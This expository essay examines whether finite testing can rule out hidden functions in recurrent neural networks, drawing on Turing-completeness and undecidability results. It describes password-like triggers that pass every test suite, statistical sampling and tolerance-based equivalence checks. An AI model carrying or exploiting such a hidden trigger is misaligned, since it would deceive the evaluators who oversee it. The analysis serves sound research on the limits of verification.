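# Whether finite input-output testing can rule out hidden functions in recurrent neural networks

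## Recurrent networks, test suites and hidden functions

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates an internal state at each step, using the same weights every time. The sequence may be the letters of a text, the samples of a sound recording or sensor readings. Engineers have built such networks for handwriting recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. The transformer, another neural network design, has largely replaced them in language work, but recurrent networks are still used where data arrive as a stream and computing power is limited.

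The internal state of a recurrent network makes it useful but also hard to test, because its output at step 500 may depend on an input at step 3. To check that the network does its job and nothing else, a tester can run it on many sequences and compare the outputs with the correct ones. But sequences can be of any length, so there are infinitely many, and the tester can run only a finite number. Several different obstacles might prevent the tester from settling the matter. Perhaps no finite set of tests would be enough, or no algorithm could decide the question, whatever information it had, or the right tests exist but would take too long to run. People often confuse these obstacles, partly because the word "impossible" is used for all of them.

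### The update rule

The simplest recurrent network goes back to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990. *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), a chapter of notes for a university course on the theory of neural networks, defines it by one equation:

h(i) = σ( V h(i−1) + W x(i) + b )

Here x(i) is the input at step i, a list of numbers. A letter becomes a list with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 everywhere else. The hidden state h(i) is the list of numbers that the network carries from step i to the next. The matrix V weights the previous hidden state, the matrix W weights the current input, and b is a list of constants. The function σ acts on each entry separately and usually keeps it within some range. A further weighted sum turns h(i) into an output.

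The network's weights are the numbers in V, W and b, the start state, and the numbers in the output sum. They stay fixed while the network runs. An optimisation procedure finds the weights of a trained network from data, whereas somebody writes down the weights of a constructed network by hand, usually for a proof.

The course notes contain a constructed network small enough to run on paper. It has two hidden units, reads the letters a and b, and clips every entry to the range from 0 to 1, so that anything negative becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. If the old hidden state is (p, q), the new one before clipping is

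- first entry: p − 2q, plus 1 if the letter is a
- second entry: −3p + 4q, plus 1 if the letter is b

and the output is the first entry after clipping. The notes start this network at (1, 0), where it stays whatever it reads. Starting it at (0, 0) gives a more interesting device. On the sequence b, a, b it runs as follows.

| Step | Letter | Old hidden state | Before clipping | New hidden state | Output |
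|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | a | (0, 1) | (−1, 4) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | b | (0, 1) | (−2, 5) | (0, 1) | 0 |

If the first letter had been a, the hidden state would have gone to (1, 0) and stayed there, and the output would have been 1 at every step. So the output always shows whether the first letter was a, no matter how many letters follow. For example, the a at step 2 in the table produces a 0, but the second a in the sequence a, a would produce a 1.

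Every entry of this hidden state is 0 or 1, so there are only four possible hidden states. That makes the network a finite-state machine, a device with finitely many internal states whose next state and output depend only on the current state and input. The notes also prove that a suitable recurrent network can reproduce any finite-state machine that accepts or rejects sequences.

### What a tester compares, and what the tester sees

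Testing needs a specification, which is the input-output behaviour the network should have. For the two-unit network, it could be "output 1 at every step if the first letter was a, and 0 otherwise". The tester runs the network on a finite set of input sequences, called a test suite, and compares its outputs with the specification.

A tester with black-box access chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) distinguishes passive testers, who draw inputs at random from a fixed distribution, from adaptive testers, who choose each input based on the outputs so far. A tester with white-box access also sees the weights and hidden states. This makes testing unnecessary for the two-unit network, because its four hidden states and two letters give only eight cases to work out by hand.

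A hidden function is input-output behaviour that departs from the specification on some inputs but does not appear on the inputs tested. Whether a behaviour counts as hidden therefore depends on the test suite, and a longer suite may expose it. The trigger is the input, or the feature of inputs, that produces the behaviour. A hidden function that somebody put in on purpose is a backdoor, but many are unintentional. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, sold to a driver who lives where it snows all the time. Snow would be the trigger for whatever the car then does wrong.

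### A device with a password

Suppose a device reads letters of the 26-letter alphabet and follows its specification until it has read one particular ten-letter password, then does something else from then on. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, calls this a combination lock machine and credits Edward Moore, who founded the theory of testing finite-state machines in 1956, with observing that a tester must try every combination.

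The lock needs only eleven internal states, one for each number of password letters matched so far, from none to ten. A wrong letter does not always reset the count to zero. For example, a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a lock that opens on the bits 0110. If a 1 follows those four bits, the machine moves to the state for two matched bits, because the last two bits, 01, are also the first two bits of the combination. The construction in the course notes uses roughly one hidden unit for each pair of state and letter, or about 286 units (11 × 26), so a recurrent network with fewer than 300 hidden units can keep the count.

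There are 26^10 possible passwords, about 1.4 × 10^14, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,500 years. The network passes every test suite that omits the correct password. Adaptive testing does not help, because every wrong password, however close, produces the same normal outputs. Packing many attempts into one long sequence helps a little, since a sequence of L letters contains L − 9 stretches of ten, but covering every password still takes about 1.4 × 10^14 letters.

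The suite of all ten-letter passwords is finite. If the tester knew that the device's only possible fault was a hidden function triggered by a ten-letter password, the suite would show whether that fault was present, and the only obstacle would be the resources needed to run it. The suite would not detect a function triggered by an eleven-letter password.

### Certain exclusion is relative to a class

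A test suite rules out hidden functions with certainty if every network in a stated class that passes it follows the specification. The class must be stated because, as Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing*, the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the device, since for any given test one can easily construct a faulty machine that passes it. For example, if the longest sequence in the suite has length L, a device that follows the specification for L letters and departs from it at the next one passes every test.

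The two-unit network shows how much the number of tests depends on the class of devices the tester can assume. Its specification is that the output always reports the first letter. If the tester knows that the device's output never changes after the first letter, two tests, the single letters a and b, exclude every fault. Now suppose the output may change until the T-th letter and stays fixed afterwards. The tester then needs all 2^T sequences of length T, because the device could fail on any sequence left out. That is 1,024 tests for T = 10 and about 10^15 for T = 50. If the tester cannot set any limit T, no finite number of tests is enough. The specification is the same in all these cases, and the device may be too, so the difference comes only from the tester's prior knowledge.

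Yannakakis describes testing as a game. The players first agree on a set U of possible devices. An opponent secretly picks one, and the tester chooses inputs, watches the outputs, and wins by giving the correct verdict at the end. Whether the tester has a winning strategy depends on U. Researchers who design test suites for finite-state machines call such a set the fault domain. Petrenko (2016) introduces it in response to the well-known statement that testing cannot show that a program has no bugs, asking whether testing can at least guarantee that no bugs of a predefined type are left.

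Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His argument leading up to this sentence is about time, although people quote the sentence as a law of logic. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The set of cases was finite, so a complete test suite was possible in principle. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them does prove it correct.

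Dijkstra repeated the remark in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, and argued that one has to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Someone who studies its internal structure may be able to show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, so a few tests can replace very many. In terms of fault domains, knowing the structure shrinks the class of devices that the tests have to tell apart.

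### Statistical exclusion

Most practical testing aims for a weaker result, statistical exclusion, which bounds, at a stated confidence, how often the network departs from the specification under a stated distribution of inputs. The tester needs no list of possible devices but must draw the test inputs at random from that distribution.

The password device would almost certainly pass such a test. If a tester draws a million ten-letter sequences at random, with every letter equally likely, the chance that the password is among them is about seven in a billion. The tester will correctly conclude that the device rarely departs from the specification under that distribution, but a person who knows the password can set it off at every attempt. Srivastava analyzes this difference in general terms, assigning the trigger a higher probability during deployment than during evaluation. A statistical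 bound from evaluation applies in deployment only to the extent that the trigger is equally likely in both.

### The argument from Turing-completeness

People often argue that finite testing must fail in principle for recurrent networks, without addressing any questions about classes or distributions.

1. Recurrent networks can compute any computable function.
2. For devices that can do this, no general procedure decides a non-trivial question about input-output behaviour.
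3. "Has no hidden function" is such a question, and a finite test suite is such a procedure.
4. The network under test is such a device.

So no finite test suite can rule out a hidden function in it.

Premise 1 is that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, meaning that as a class they can compute every function a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the theorem behind this premise in the 1990s. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) takes the step towards premise 2, observing that the questions known to be undecidable for Turing machines are therefore undecidable for recurrent networks too. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every device in the class.

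Premise 2, in its most general form, is Rice's theorem (1953). In *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove a version of it for an idealised device called an RNN machine. Their version covers every property that depends only on what function a device computes, not on how it computes it, as long as some devices have the property and others lack it. One of their examples is robustness to small changes in input. Conformity to a specification seems to be a property of the same sort, which gives the first half of premise 3. In the wider discussion of machine behaviour, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether an "intelligent moral machine" could compute a given function.

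The theorems behind premises 1 and 2 are settled mathematics, although premise 1 as worded omits conditions that the proof needs, such as numbers of unlimited precision. Premises 3 and 4 are disputed. The dispute over premise 3 is about whether a theorem on procedures that must give the right answer for every device has any bearing on a test suite run on one device or a limited class of them. Dantsin and Wolpert say that their result does not rule out algorithms for restricted classes of networks. The dispute over premise 4 is about whether a network on real hardware, which stores each entry of its hidden state in a fixed number of bits, belongs to the class that the theorems describe.

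## What the Turing-completeness theorem says about recurrent networks

Premise 1 of the argument holds that recurrent networks can compute any computable function. Siegelmann and Sontag proved this by showing how to turn the instruction table of any Turing machine into the weights of a recurrent network. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) gave an early version that needed just under 100,000 units. They later noted that its number encoding made the network exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) used a better encoding, which stored a whole memory in the digits of one fraction.

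Their network uses the same update rule as the two-unit network described earlier, and σ again clips every entry to the range from 0 to 1, but the hidden state can now also hold fractions.

### A stack of bits as one number

A Turing machine has a control unit with finitely many states, an endless tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it writes a symbol, moves the head one cell left or right, and changes state. The tape is hard for a network to simulate because it can hold any number of symbols, while the network has a fixed number of units.

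If a Turing machine's tape is cut at the head, each half behaves like a stack, a store in which only the top item, here the symbol nearest the head, is accessible. Moving the head right pops (removes) the top symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes (adds) another onto the left-hand one. A control unit with two stacks can therefore do everything a Turing machine can.

Siegelmann and Sontag keep each stack in a single number, written in base 4. The bit 0 becomes the digit 1, the bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. An empty stack is the number 0. The stack 1, 0, 1 thus becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is

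3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

If q is the value of the stack and t its top bit, the stack operations are

- push 0: q/4 + 1/4
- push 1: q/4 + 3/4
- read the top bit: σ(4q − 2)
- pop: 4q − 2t − 1
- check whether the stack holds anything: σ(4q)

Dividing by 4 shifts every digit one place to the right and makes room for a new top digit. Multiplying by 4 shifts the top digit in front of the point, and subtracting 2t + 1 removes it. Here is one push and one pop on the stack above.

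| Operation | Calculation | Result | In base 4 | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Read top | σ(3.44 − 2) = σ(1.44) | 1 | | |
| Push 0 | 55/256 + 1/4 | 119/256 | 0.1313 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Read top | σ(1.86 − 2) = σ(−0.14) | 0 | | |
| Pop | 4 × 119/256 − 0 − 1 | 55/64 | 0.313 | 1, 0, 1 |

A stack's encoding never uses the digits 0 and 2, which leaves gaps between the possible values of q. The value is at least 3/4 when the top bit is 1 and between 1/4 and 1/2 when it is 0. So 4q − 2 is either at least 1 or at most 0, and clipping it gives exactly the top bit. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because a stack holding a single 1 would be encoded as 1/2, and a stack with a 0 above a long run of ones could come arbitrarily close to 1/2. No fixed set of weights could then distinguish a top bit of 1 from a top bit of 0 for stacks of every height.

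### From two stacks to a universal network

The state of the control unit and the top bits determine which of these operations the network should perform. It must carry out one operation and suppress the rest, which amounts to multiplying the result of the chosen operation by 1 and the other results by 0. But a unit in this kind of network only adds up weighted inputs and clips the sum, so it cannot multiply two values. Jordan Pollack had earlier designed a universal network that did multiply, and conjectured that multiplication was necessary for universality.

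Clipping makes the multiplication unnecessary. If c is a bit and q lies between 0 and 1, then

c × q = σ(q + c − 1).

When c is 1 the right-hand side is q, and when c is 0 the sum is at most 0, so clipping returns 0. A unit can also check whether several bits are all 1 by adding them, subtracting one less than their number, and clipping the result. Siegelmann and Sontag represent the Turing machine's control unit with one hidden unit per state, where the unit for the current state holds 1 and the others hold 0. Other units detect each combination of state, top bits and empty stacks, and their outputs switch on the right operations. In the 1992 version, the network takes four updates to reproduce one step of the Turing machine, plus time proportional to the input's length to load the input.

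A universal Turing machine runs any program written on its tape. Because it is itself a Turing machine, the construction also yields a universal recurrent network, whose weights stay the same whatever program it runs. The 1992 paper gives its size as 1,058 units. In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag reduce this to 886 and remove the delay, so the simulation runs in real time. The calculation behind the 886 is in Siegelmann's 1993 doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks*. She estimates that a universal machine with two stacks needs 84 control states, which lead to 108 units in a main layer and 762 in a hidden layer. Input and output take another 16. She calls the estimate very conservative.

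It was. Chung and Siegelmann (2021), in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a universal network of 40 units, based on a Turing machine with six states and four tape symbols. The small machine is slow: to reproduce T steps of another machine it needs a number of steps that may grow as the sixth power of T. (They also credit the 1995 article with 1,058 units, although its abstract gives 886.)

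Many trained networks have more than 886 units, so they are large enough for the theorem's construction. But the construction also needs numbers of unlimited precision, unlimited time after the input ends, and weights chosen to fit the Turing machine. Most networks a tester will meet satisfy none of these conditions.

### Fixed precision

Pushing a symbol adds a base-4 digit to the stack's value, which takes two more bits. A number in the common 32-bit floating-point format has 24 significant bits, enough for twelve symbols. The 64-bit format has 53, enough for twenty-six.

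A stack of ones is a simple example of what goes wrong after that. Twelve pushes onto an empty stack give 1 − 1/4^12, which the 32-bit format can represent exactly. The thirteenth should give 1 − 1/4^13, but the nearest number in the format is 1. The top bit still reads correctly as 1, but a pop gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and so does every pop after it. The stack therefore never empties, and a simulated program that pops until the stack is empty will run forever.

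The theorem requires only finitely many digits at any moment, but their number must have no limit set in advance. Siegelmann proves that a network running for T steps needs only a number of bits proportional to T. Real hardware does have a fixed limit. If the hidden state has d entries of b bits each, it can take at most 2^(db) different values, so the network is a finite-state machine, like the two-unit network with its four hidden states. Siegelmann treats this as obvious, remarking that a finite network with constant precision is essentially a finite automaton, which is another name for a finite-state machine.

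How much depends on the numbers becomes clear from her results for different kinds of weights.

| Weights | What the networks can recognise, given unlimited time |
|---|---|
| Integers | What finite-state machines can recognise |
| Rational numbers | What Turing machines can recognise |
| Real numbers | Every set of sequences, including those no Turing machine can recognise |

The two-unit network's hidden state never left the values 0 and 1 because its weights are integers. The proof explains the surprising result in the last row. Yang, in the lecture slides *Turing Machines and RNNs*, encodes all the sequences that the network should accept, shortest first, in the digits of a few real numbers, one for each symbol of the alphabet. The network then compares its input with one entry after another. Those numbers already contain every answer, but in general nobody could compute them, let alone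 store them. Few people would conclude from this theorem that a recurrent network on a graphics card can solve problems that no computer program can. The theorem for rational weights requires much less, since its weights are short fractions and only the hidden state needs ever more digits, but a graphics card does not meet that requirement either.

This refutes premise 4 as far as memory is concerned. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem does not cover recurrent networks with a fixed number of units and a fixed number of bits per unit.

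A laptop also has finite memory, so it too is a finite-state machine, yet computer scientists apply the theory of Turing machines to laptop programs all the time because a laptop has too many states to go through one by one. The same may well be true of a large recurrent network, so it is reasonable to object that the theory is useful there too. But the obstacle would then be the amount of testing, and an argument about that has to say how many states there are and how many tests they require, which Turing-completeness does not establish.

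### Errors and noise

A digital network at least makes the same rounding errors every time. But the construction is also sensitive to errors that vary from run to run, because each pop multiplies any error in the stack's value by four. After ten pops, an error of one millionth grows to about 1, which makes the stack's value meaningless.

Siegelmann points out that recurrent networks have a weak form of robustness. Over any finite period, small enough changes to the weights, the function σ or the updates do not affect the computation. The permissible error depends on the length of the period, and is smaller for longer computations that use deep stacks.

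Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small random disturbances in the outputs of the internal units, such as Gaussian noise, reduce the power of such networks to that of finite-state machines. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, show that under Gaussian noise the networks cannot do many tasks that a finite-state machine can do. The two-unit network illustrates why, because it has to remember the first letter until the sequence ends. If noise has a fixed chance, however small, of switching the hidden state between (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, the output on a long enough sequence will have almost nothing to do with the first letter.

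These results concern analog devices, where a voltage or a current represents each number. Digital hardware keeps such noise out by storing every number as bits, with a wide margin between 0 and 1. But it can store only a finite number of bits, so it also lacks the unlimited memory.

### Time after the input ends

In the 1992 construction, the network has two input lines. One carries the bits of the input, and the other stays at 1 until the input ends. Most of the computation happens afterwards. In Yang's version, the network reads a word, then a marker, and then one blank symbol after another. It produces a neutral output at each blank until the simulated Turing machine halts, and then it outputs "accept" or "reject". If the machine never halts, the neutral outputs never end, so an observer who has seen only neutral outputs cannot tell whether an answer will come.

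Engineers seldom use recurrent networks like this. A network that labels sensor readings gives an output at every reading, so after n readings it has made n updates. As Yang notes, limiting the number of intermediate steps also limits how many steps the simulated Turing machine can take. Running the network on any particular input will therefore always produce its output.

A time limit alone does not turn the network into a finite-state machine. Suppose a hidden function activates when the letters after a marker repeat the letters before it in reverse order. A network with unlimited precision can detect this trigger with one update per letter by pushing each letter onto a stack until the marker comes, then popping the stack to compare. It can do this for sequences of any length, which no finite-state machine can. At 32-bit precision, a network with one such stack, reading a two-letter alphabet,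 can detect the trigger only if at most twelve letters come before the marker. Splitting the stack over more units would raise this limit in proportion to their number but not remove it.

Precision is the condition that matters most for a tester. The set of possible hidden functions for a given number of units is finite if precision is fixed, even if the network runs forever, but infinite if precision is unlimited, even under a strict time limit.

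### Memory that grows

Chung and Siegelmann agree that unlimited precision is impractical, so they give every unit a fixed precision, enough for p tape symbols, where p can be as low as 2. The symbols nearest the tape head stay in the network, and the rest go into an external stack, where each cell holds a number encoding p symbols.

For example, if each cell holds three symbols and there are eight symbols to the left of the head, the external stack holds six of them in two cells, and the network holds the two nearest the head. After the head moves left twice, those two are used up, and the network retrieves the next three by removing the top cell from the stack. Two units control each external stack, one to add cells and one to remove them. The network needs 54 units and two of these stacks to simulate any Turing machine. It does so by running a small universal machine, with three network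 updates for each of that machine's steps.

The 54 units are a finite-state machine, and the memory that makes the system universal lies outside them. Chung and Siegelmann also show that if the stacks cannot grow, the network can simulate only Turing machines with a tape of limited size, and the number of units it needs is proportional to that size. They list three places to keep an unlimited tape: in the digits of a few units' values, in an unlimited number of units, or in a separate memory that grows. A recurrent network in ordinary use has none of these.

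The distinction matters when someone does attach a memory. If a program lets a recurrent network write to storage and add more whenever it runs out, the test covers both the network and the storage, and testers can infer little about what the pair can do from a limit on the number of hidden states. Standard training adjusts weights by following derivatives, so it cannot directly train Chung and Siegelmann's stacks, because adding and removing a cell are not differentiable operations. Such stacks are therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

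### LSTMs, GRUs and state-space layers

Recurrent networks used in practice rarely have the theorem's plain update rule. For many years the most common designs were the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) that at finite precision an LSTM can count but a GRU cannot.

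The reason lies in how the two update their memory. In simplified form, with u as a new value between −1 and 1 and with f, g and z as "gates" between 0 and 1, the rules are

- LSTM: new memory = f × old memory + g × u
- GRU: new memory = z × old memory + (1 − z) × u

When an LSTM's forget and input gates are both 1, a candidate value of u = 1 adds one to its memory and u = −1 subtracts one. An LSTM can therefore check whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's. A GRU's new memory is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. At a fixed precision, the range contains only finitely many numbers, so the GRU cannot count beyond a fixed limit.

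The LSTM has a limit too. "Finite precision" in this comparison lets the counter grow as large as necessary, but a 32-bit floating-point counter stops at 2^24, or 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number gives the same number after rounding. An LSTM on real hardware is therefore still a finite-state machine, but it can count millions of letters with a single unit of memory. It could follow its specification for a million letters and depart from it at the next, so a short test may not be enough even though the machine is finite-state.

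Recurrent layers have also returned to language models in a new form. A state-space layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a term computed from the current input, but does not apply a function such as σ to the result. The matrix may also depend on the current input. Because the update is linear in the hidden state, hardware can process all positions of a training text in parallel. IBM's Granite 4.0 family (October 2025) includes models that combine state-space layers called Mamba-2 with transformer attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) uses a related linear recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, in three out of every four layers. The attention layers in these hybrids store data for every earlier token, so the model's total memory grows as it processes more text, up to the maximum text length it accepts.

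The linear layers can do less than the plain recurrent network, which can imitate every finite-state machine. A finite-state machine needs two states to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. A linear layer can do this by multiplying a stored number by −1 at every 1, but many such layers only allow multipliers between 0 and 1. On a sequence of all 1s, their stored number moves in one direction until, at a fixed precision, it stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating. Grazzi and colleagues proved this limit in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2025) and showed that allowing negative multipliers removes it. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal argued in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that, if a standard conjecture of complexity theory is true, common state-space models cannot keep track of five objects that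 are repeatedly rearranged. A finite-state machine can do this with 120 states, one for each arrangement.

A linear layer can still carry a hidden function. A stored number keeps its value if the layer multiplies it by 1 at each step, so the layer can record that a trigger has appeared and keep that record for the rest of the sequence.

### Some weights, and the weights under test

Even if somebody built a recurrent network with unlimited precision and unlimited time, Premise 4 would not follow. The theorem states that for every Turing machine there is a recurrent network that imitates it, not that every recurrent network imitates a complicated Turing machine.

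Setting all the weights and the start state of the 886-unit universal network to 0 leaves it in the Turing-complete class, because it has the same number of units and its precision and time are still unlimited. But the network now outputs 0 at every step, whatever it reads, so it has no hidden function if its specification is to always output 0. Similarly, Python is Turing-complete, but we can still tell what a one-line Python program that prints "hello" does.

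The universal network gets its power from the instruction table that Siegelmann and Sontag wrote into its weights. Finding out whether a trained network's weights contain anything comparable requires studying how training works and what it produces. The theorem can't settle this, because the universal network and a network whose weights are all zero belong to the same class.

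## What undecidability implies for testing, and what it does not

Premises 2 and 3 of the argument still need checking. Premise 2 is that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about the input-output behaviour of devices that can compute every computable function. Premise 3 is that whether a network has a hidden function is such a question, and that a finite test suite is such a procedure. Suppose for now that the network has unlimited precision, which real hardware lacks.

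### Rice's theorem

A property of a device is extensional if it depends only on the function the device computes. Running in polynomial time is not extensional, as Dantsin and Wolpert point out, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. "Has no hidden function" is not quite extensional either, because whether a function is hidden also depends on the test suite. "Follows the specification on every input" is extensional, so premise 3 should use that property.

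Rice's theorem states that any extensional property held by some Turing machines but not others is undecidable. The proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given Turing machine M, started on an empty tape, ever stops. No algorithm answers this correctly for every M, a result that goes back to Turing's work of 1936.

Take any such property, and suppose that a machine that runs forever on every input lacks it. (If such a machine has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Some other machine G has the property. For every M, one can then build a machine that does the following with an input x:

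1. Run M on an empty tape, ignoring x.
2. If M stops, run G on x and output the result.

If M stops, the new machine computes the same function as G, so it has the property. If M never stops, the new machine runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

The algorithm in this theorem receives the machine's complete description, which corresponds to white-box access. A black-box tester has less information. However, the machines in the proof may run forever without producing any output, which cannot happen in a network that gives an output after every letter.

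A different construction covers such networks. For each Turing machine M, there is a device that, after reading t letters, runs M for t steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped and 0 otherwise. The device always answers because it runs M for only t steps. If the specification is to output 0 at every step, the device follows it exactly when M never stops. So no algorithm can tell, for every device that always answers, whether it follows even this simple specification, and Premise 2 is correct for the question that matters to a tester.

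### The RNN machine

Dantsin and Wolpert prove Rice's theorem for a device they designed themselves, because no existing definition of a recurrent network suited their purpose. Their RNN machine has a numbered list of instructions, called a program, and an endless row of registers that are each empty or hold a natural number. Four instructions come from the abacus machine, a simple model of a computer. They stop the machine, set a register to 0, add 1 to a register, and subtract 1 from a register. The add and subtract instructions jump to another instruction if there is nothing to add to or subtract from. Three more instructions add two vectors, multiply a vector by a matrix, and replace the negative entries of a vector with 0.

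An ordinary recurrent network has a fixed number of units and no program. In an RNN machine, even the matrix is stored in registers, so the program can overwrite the weights as it runs. The proof that RNN machines can compute everything computable does not use the vector instructions, so it would work even if the machine had no neural operations. It converts the input into a number, runs the instructions of an abacus machine on it, and converts the result back.

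The conclusion still holds for networks with fixed weights, and the proof is shorter. In its general form, Rice's theorem applies to any kind of device for which one algorithm translates Turing machines into equivalent devices and another translates the devices into equivalent Turing machines. Siegelmann and Sontag's stack construction translates Turing machines into networks. Networks with rational weights can be translated into Turing machines, because a Turing machine can simulate them by doing the arithmetic. Rice's theorem therefore covers fixed-weight networks if they have unlimited precision and can compute for as long as they need after the input ends.

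### Networks that stop at the last letter

Most networks get no extra time after the input. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that update once per letter and stop at the last one. These networks are language models, which after each letter give a probability for every possible next letter and for the end of the text. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities given to each of its letters and to its end. The weights are rational numbers and precision is unlimited. The function σ only replaces negative entries with 0, but the networks can still do the same things, because clipping v to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as taking max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1), which needs two units instead of one.

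The problem remains undecidable because a long input gives the network time to compute. If the alphabet has only the letter a, the input contains no information except its length, but each additional a lets the network simulate M for another step. Chen and colleagues adapt Siegelmann and Sontag's construction to build a network in which the difference between two units' values is 1 at step T if M stops after T steps, and 0 at every other step. This is the alarm for M with fixed weights, except that it stays on for only one step. An extra unit that stores the signal would keep it on.

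To prove that no algorithm can decide whether two networks are equivalent, Chen and colleagues use this difference as the score for ending the text and 0 as the score for the letter a. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The text then ends with probability 1/2 at every step except step T, where the probability is e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. A second network ends the text with probability 1/2 at every step. The two networks are equivalent exactly when M never stops.

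A tester who only read texts that the first network generated would have little chance of noticing the difference, because a text reaches T letters with probability 1/2^T, which is about 8 × 10^−31 for T = 100. A tester who could feed the network 100 letters and read the probabilities would find the difference immediately, but would have to know to try that length.

Chen and colleagues also ask whether a network is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1. In an inconsistent network, some of the probability belongs to texts that never end. Their example network contains the alarm mechanism and is consistent exactly when M stops. If M never stops, the finite texts have a total probability of about 0.14. Training does not guarantee consistency, at least for networks with two layers. Chen and colleagues construct an inconsistent one whose weights standard training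 would leave unchanged, because all the derivatives are 0.

Consistency makes one of Chen and colleagues' questions decidable, namely whether any text has a probability above some threshold c. An algorithm can list all texts, shortest first, and add up their probabilities. If it finds a text above c, the answer is yes. If it has found none by the time the total exceeds 1 − c, the answer is no, because the remaining texts share less than c between them. Consistency guarantees that the total will eventually exceed 1 − c. Without that guarantee the question is undecidable, which Chen and colleagues prove by building a network in which a text with a probability above 0.12 exists exactly when M stops.

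| Question | All networks of this kind | Consistent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Do the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1? | Undecidable | Yes, by definition |
| Does any text have a probability above c? | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Do two networks give every text the same probability? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Could a network with fewer hidden units do the same? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

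The last two entries in the right-hand column follow from the networks in the equivalence proof. Both networks end the text with a probability of at least 1/2 at every step, so the probability that the text never ends is 0, which makes both networks consistent.

A problem can be decidable even if solving it takes an extremely long time. If M stops after T steps, the most probable text in Chen and colleagues' example is longer than T letters. A busy beaver number is the longest time that a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before stopping, and it grows faster than any computable function of the number of states. So no computable function of the network's size can bound the length of its most probable text.

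If the algorithm only has to consider texts whose length is at most some polynomial in the network's size, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed text is then easy, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by building a network that evaluates a logical formula. The text's letters, 0 and 1, set the variables to false or true, and a text becomes much more probable if it makes the formula true. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 905 hidden units. The network works like the password device, except that the password is now a solution to the formula, so someone who can read the formula from the weights still has to solve it.

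### Comparison with a finite-state machine

The question is undecidable even when the specification is simple. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a recurrent language model is equivalent to a probabilistic finite-state machine, which chooses its next state at random with fixed probabilities. This holds even if the machine has a single state and ends the text with probability 1/2 after every letter. The proof again depends on a network that simulates a Turing machine.

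Marzouk and de la Higuera also prove that deciding whether the two agree on all texts of up to L letters is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. This hardness is measured against the length of the problem's statement, which contains L written in binary, so a limit of a million letters takes only 20 digits. The proof uses a one-letter alphabet, which has only one text of each length, so a tester could feed the network L letters once and read all the relevant probabilities on the way. The theorem rules out a much faster general method, but it does not imply that the tester needs exponentially many tests.

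For a consistent network and a consistent machine, they show that an algorithm can decide whether the two assign any text probabilities that differ by more than c. The algorithm again goes through the texts until those it has checked account for all but c of the probability under both the network and the machine. None of the remaining texts can then have probabilities that differ by more than c. Without the tolerance c, the question is whether the probabilities are exactly equal, which remains undecidable.

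But a hidden function can fall within this tolerance. If a trigger is 100 letters long and the model itself would almost never generate it, every text that begins with the trigger has a tiny probability. The model can then do anything after the trigger without changing the probability of any whole text by more than c, yet a user who types in the trigger sees the full effect. Statistical exclusion has the same weakness.

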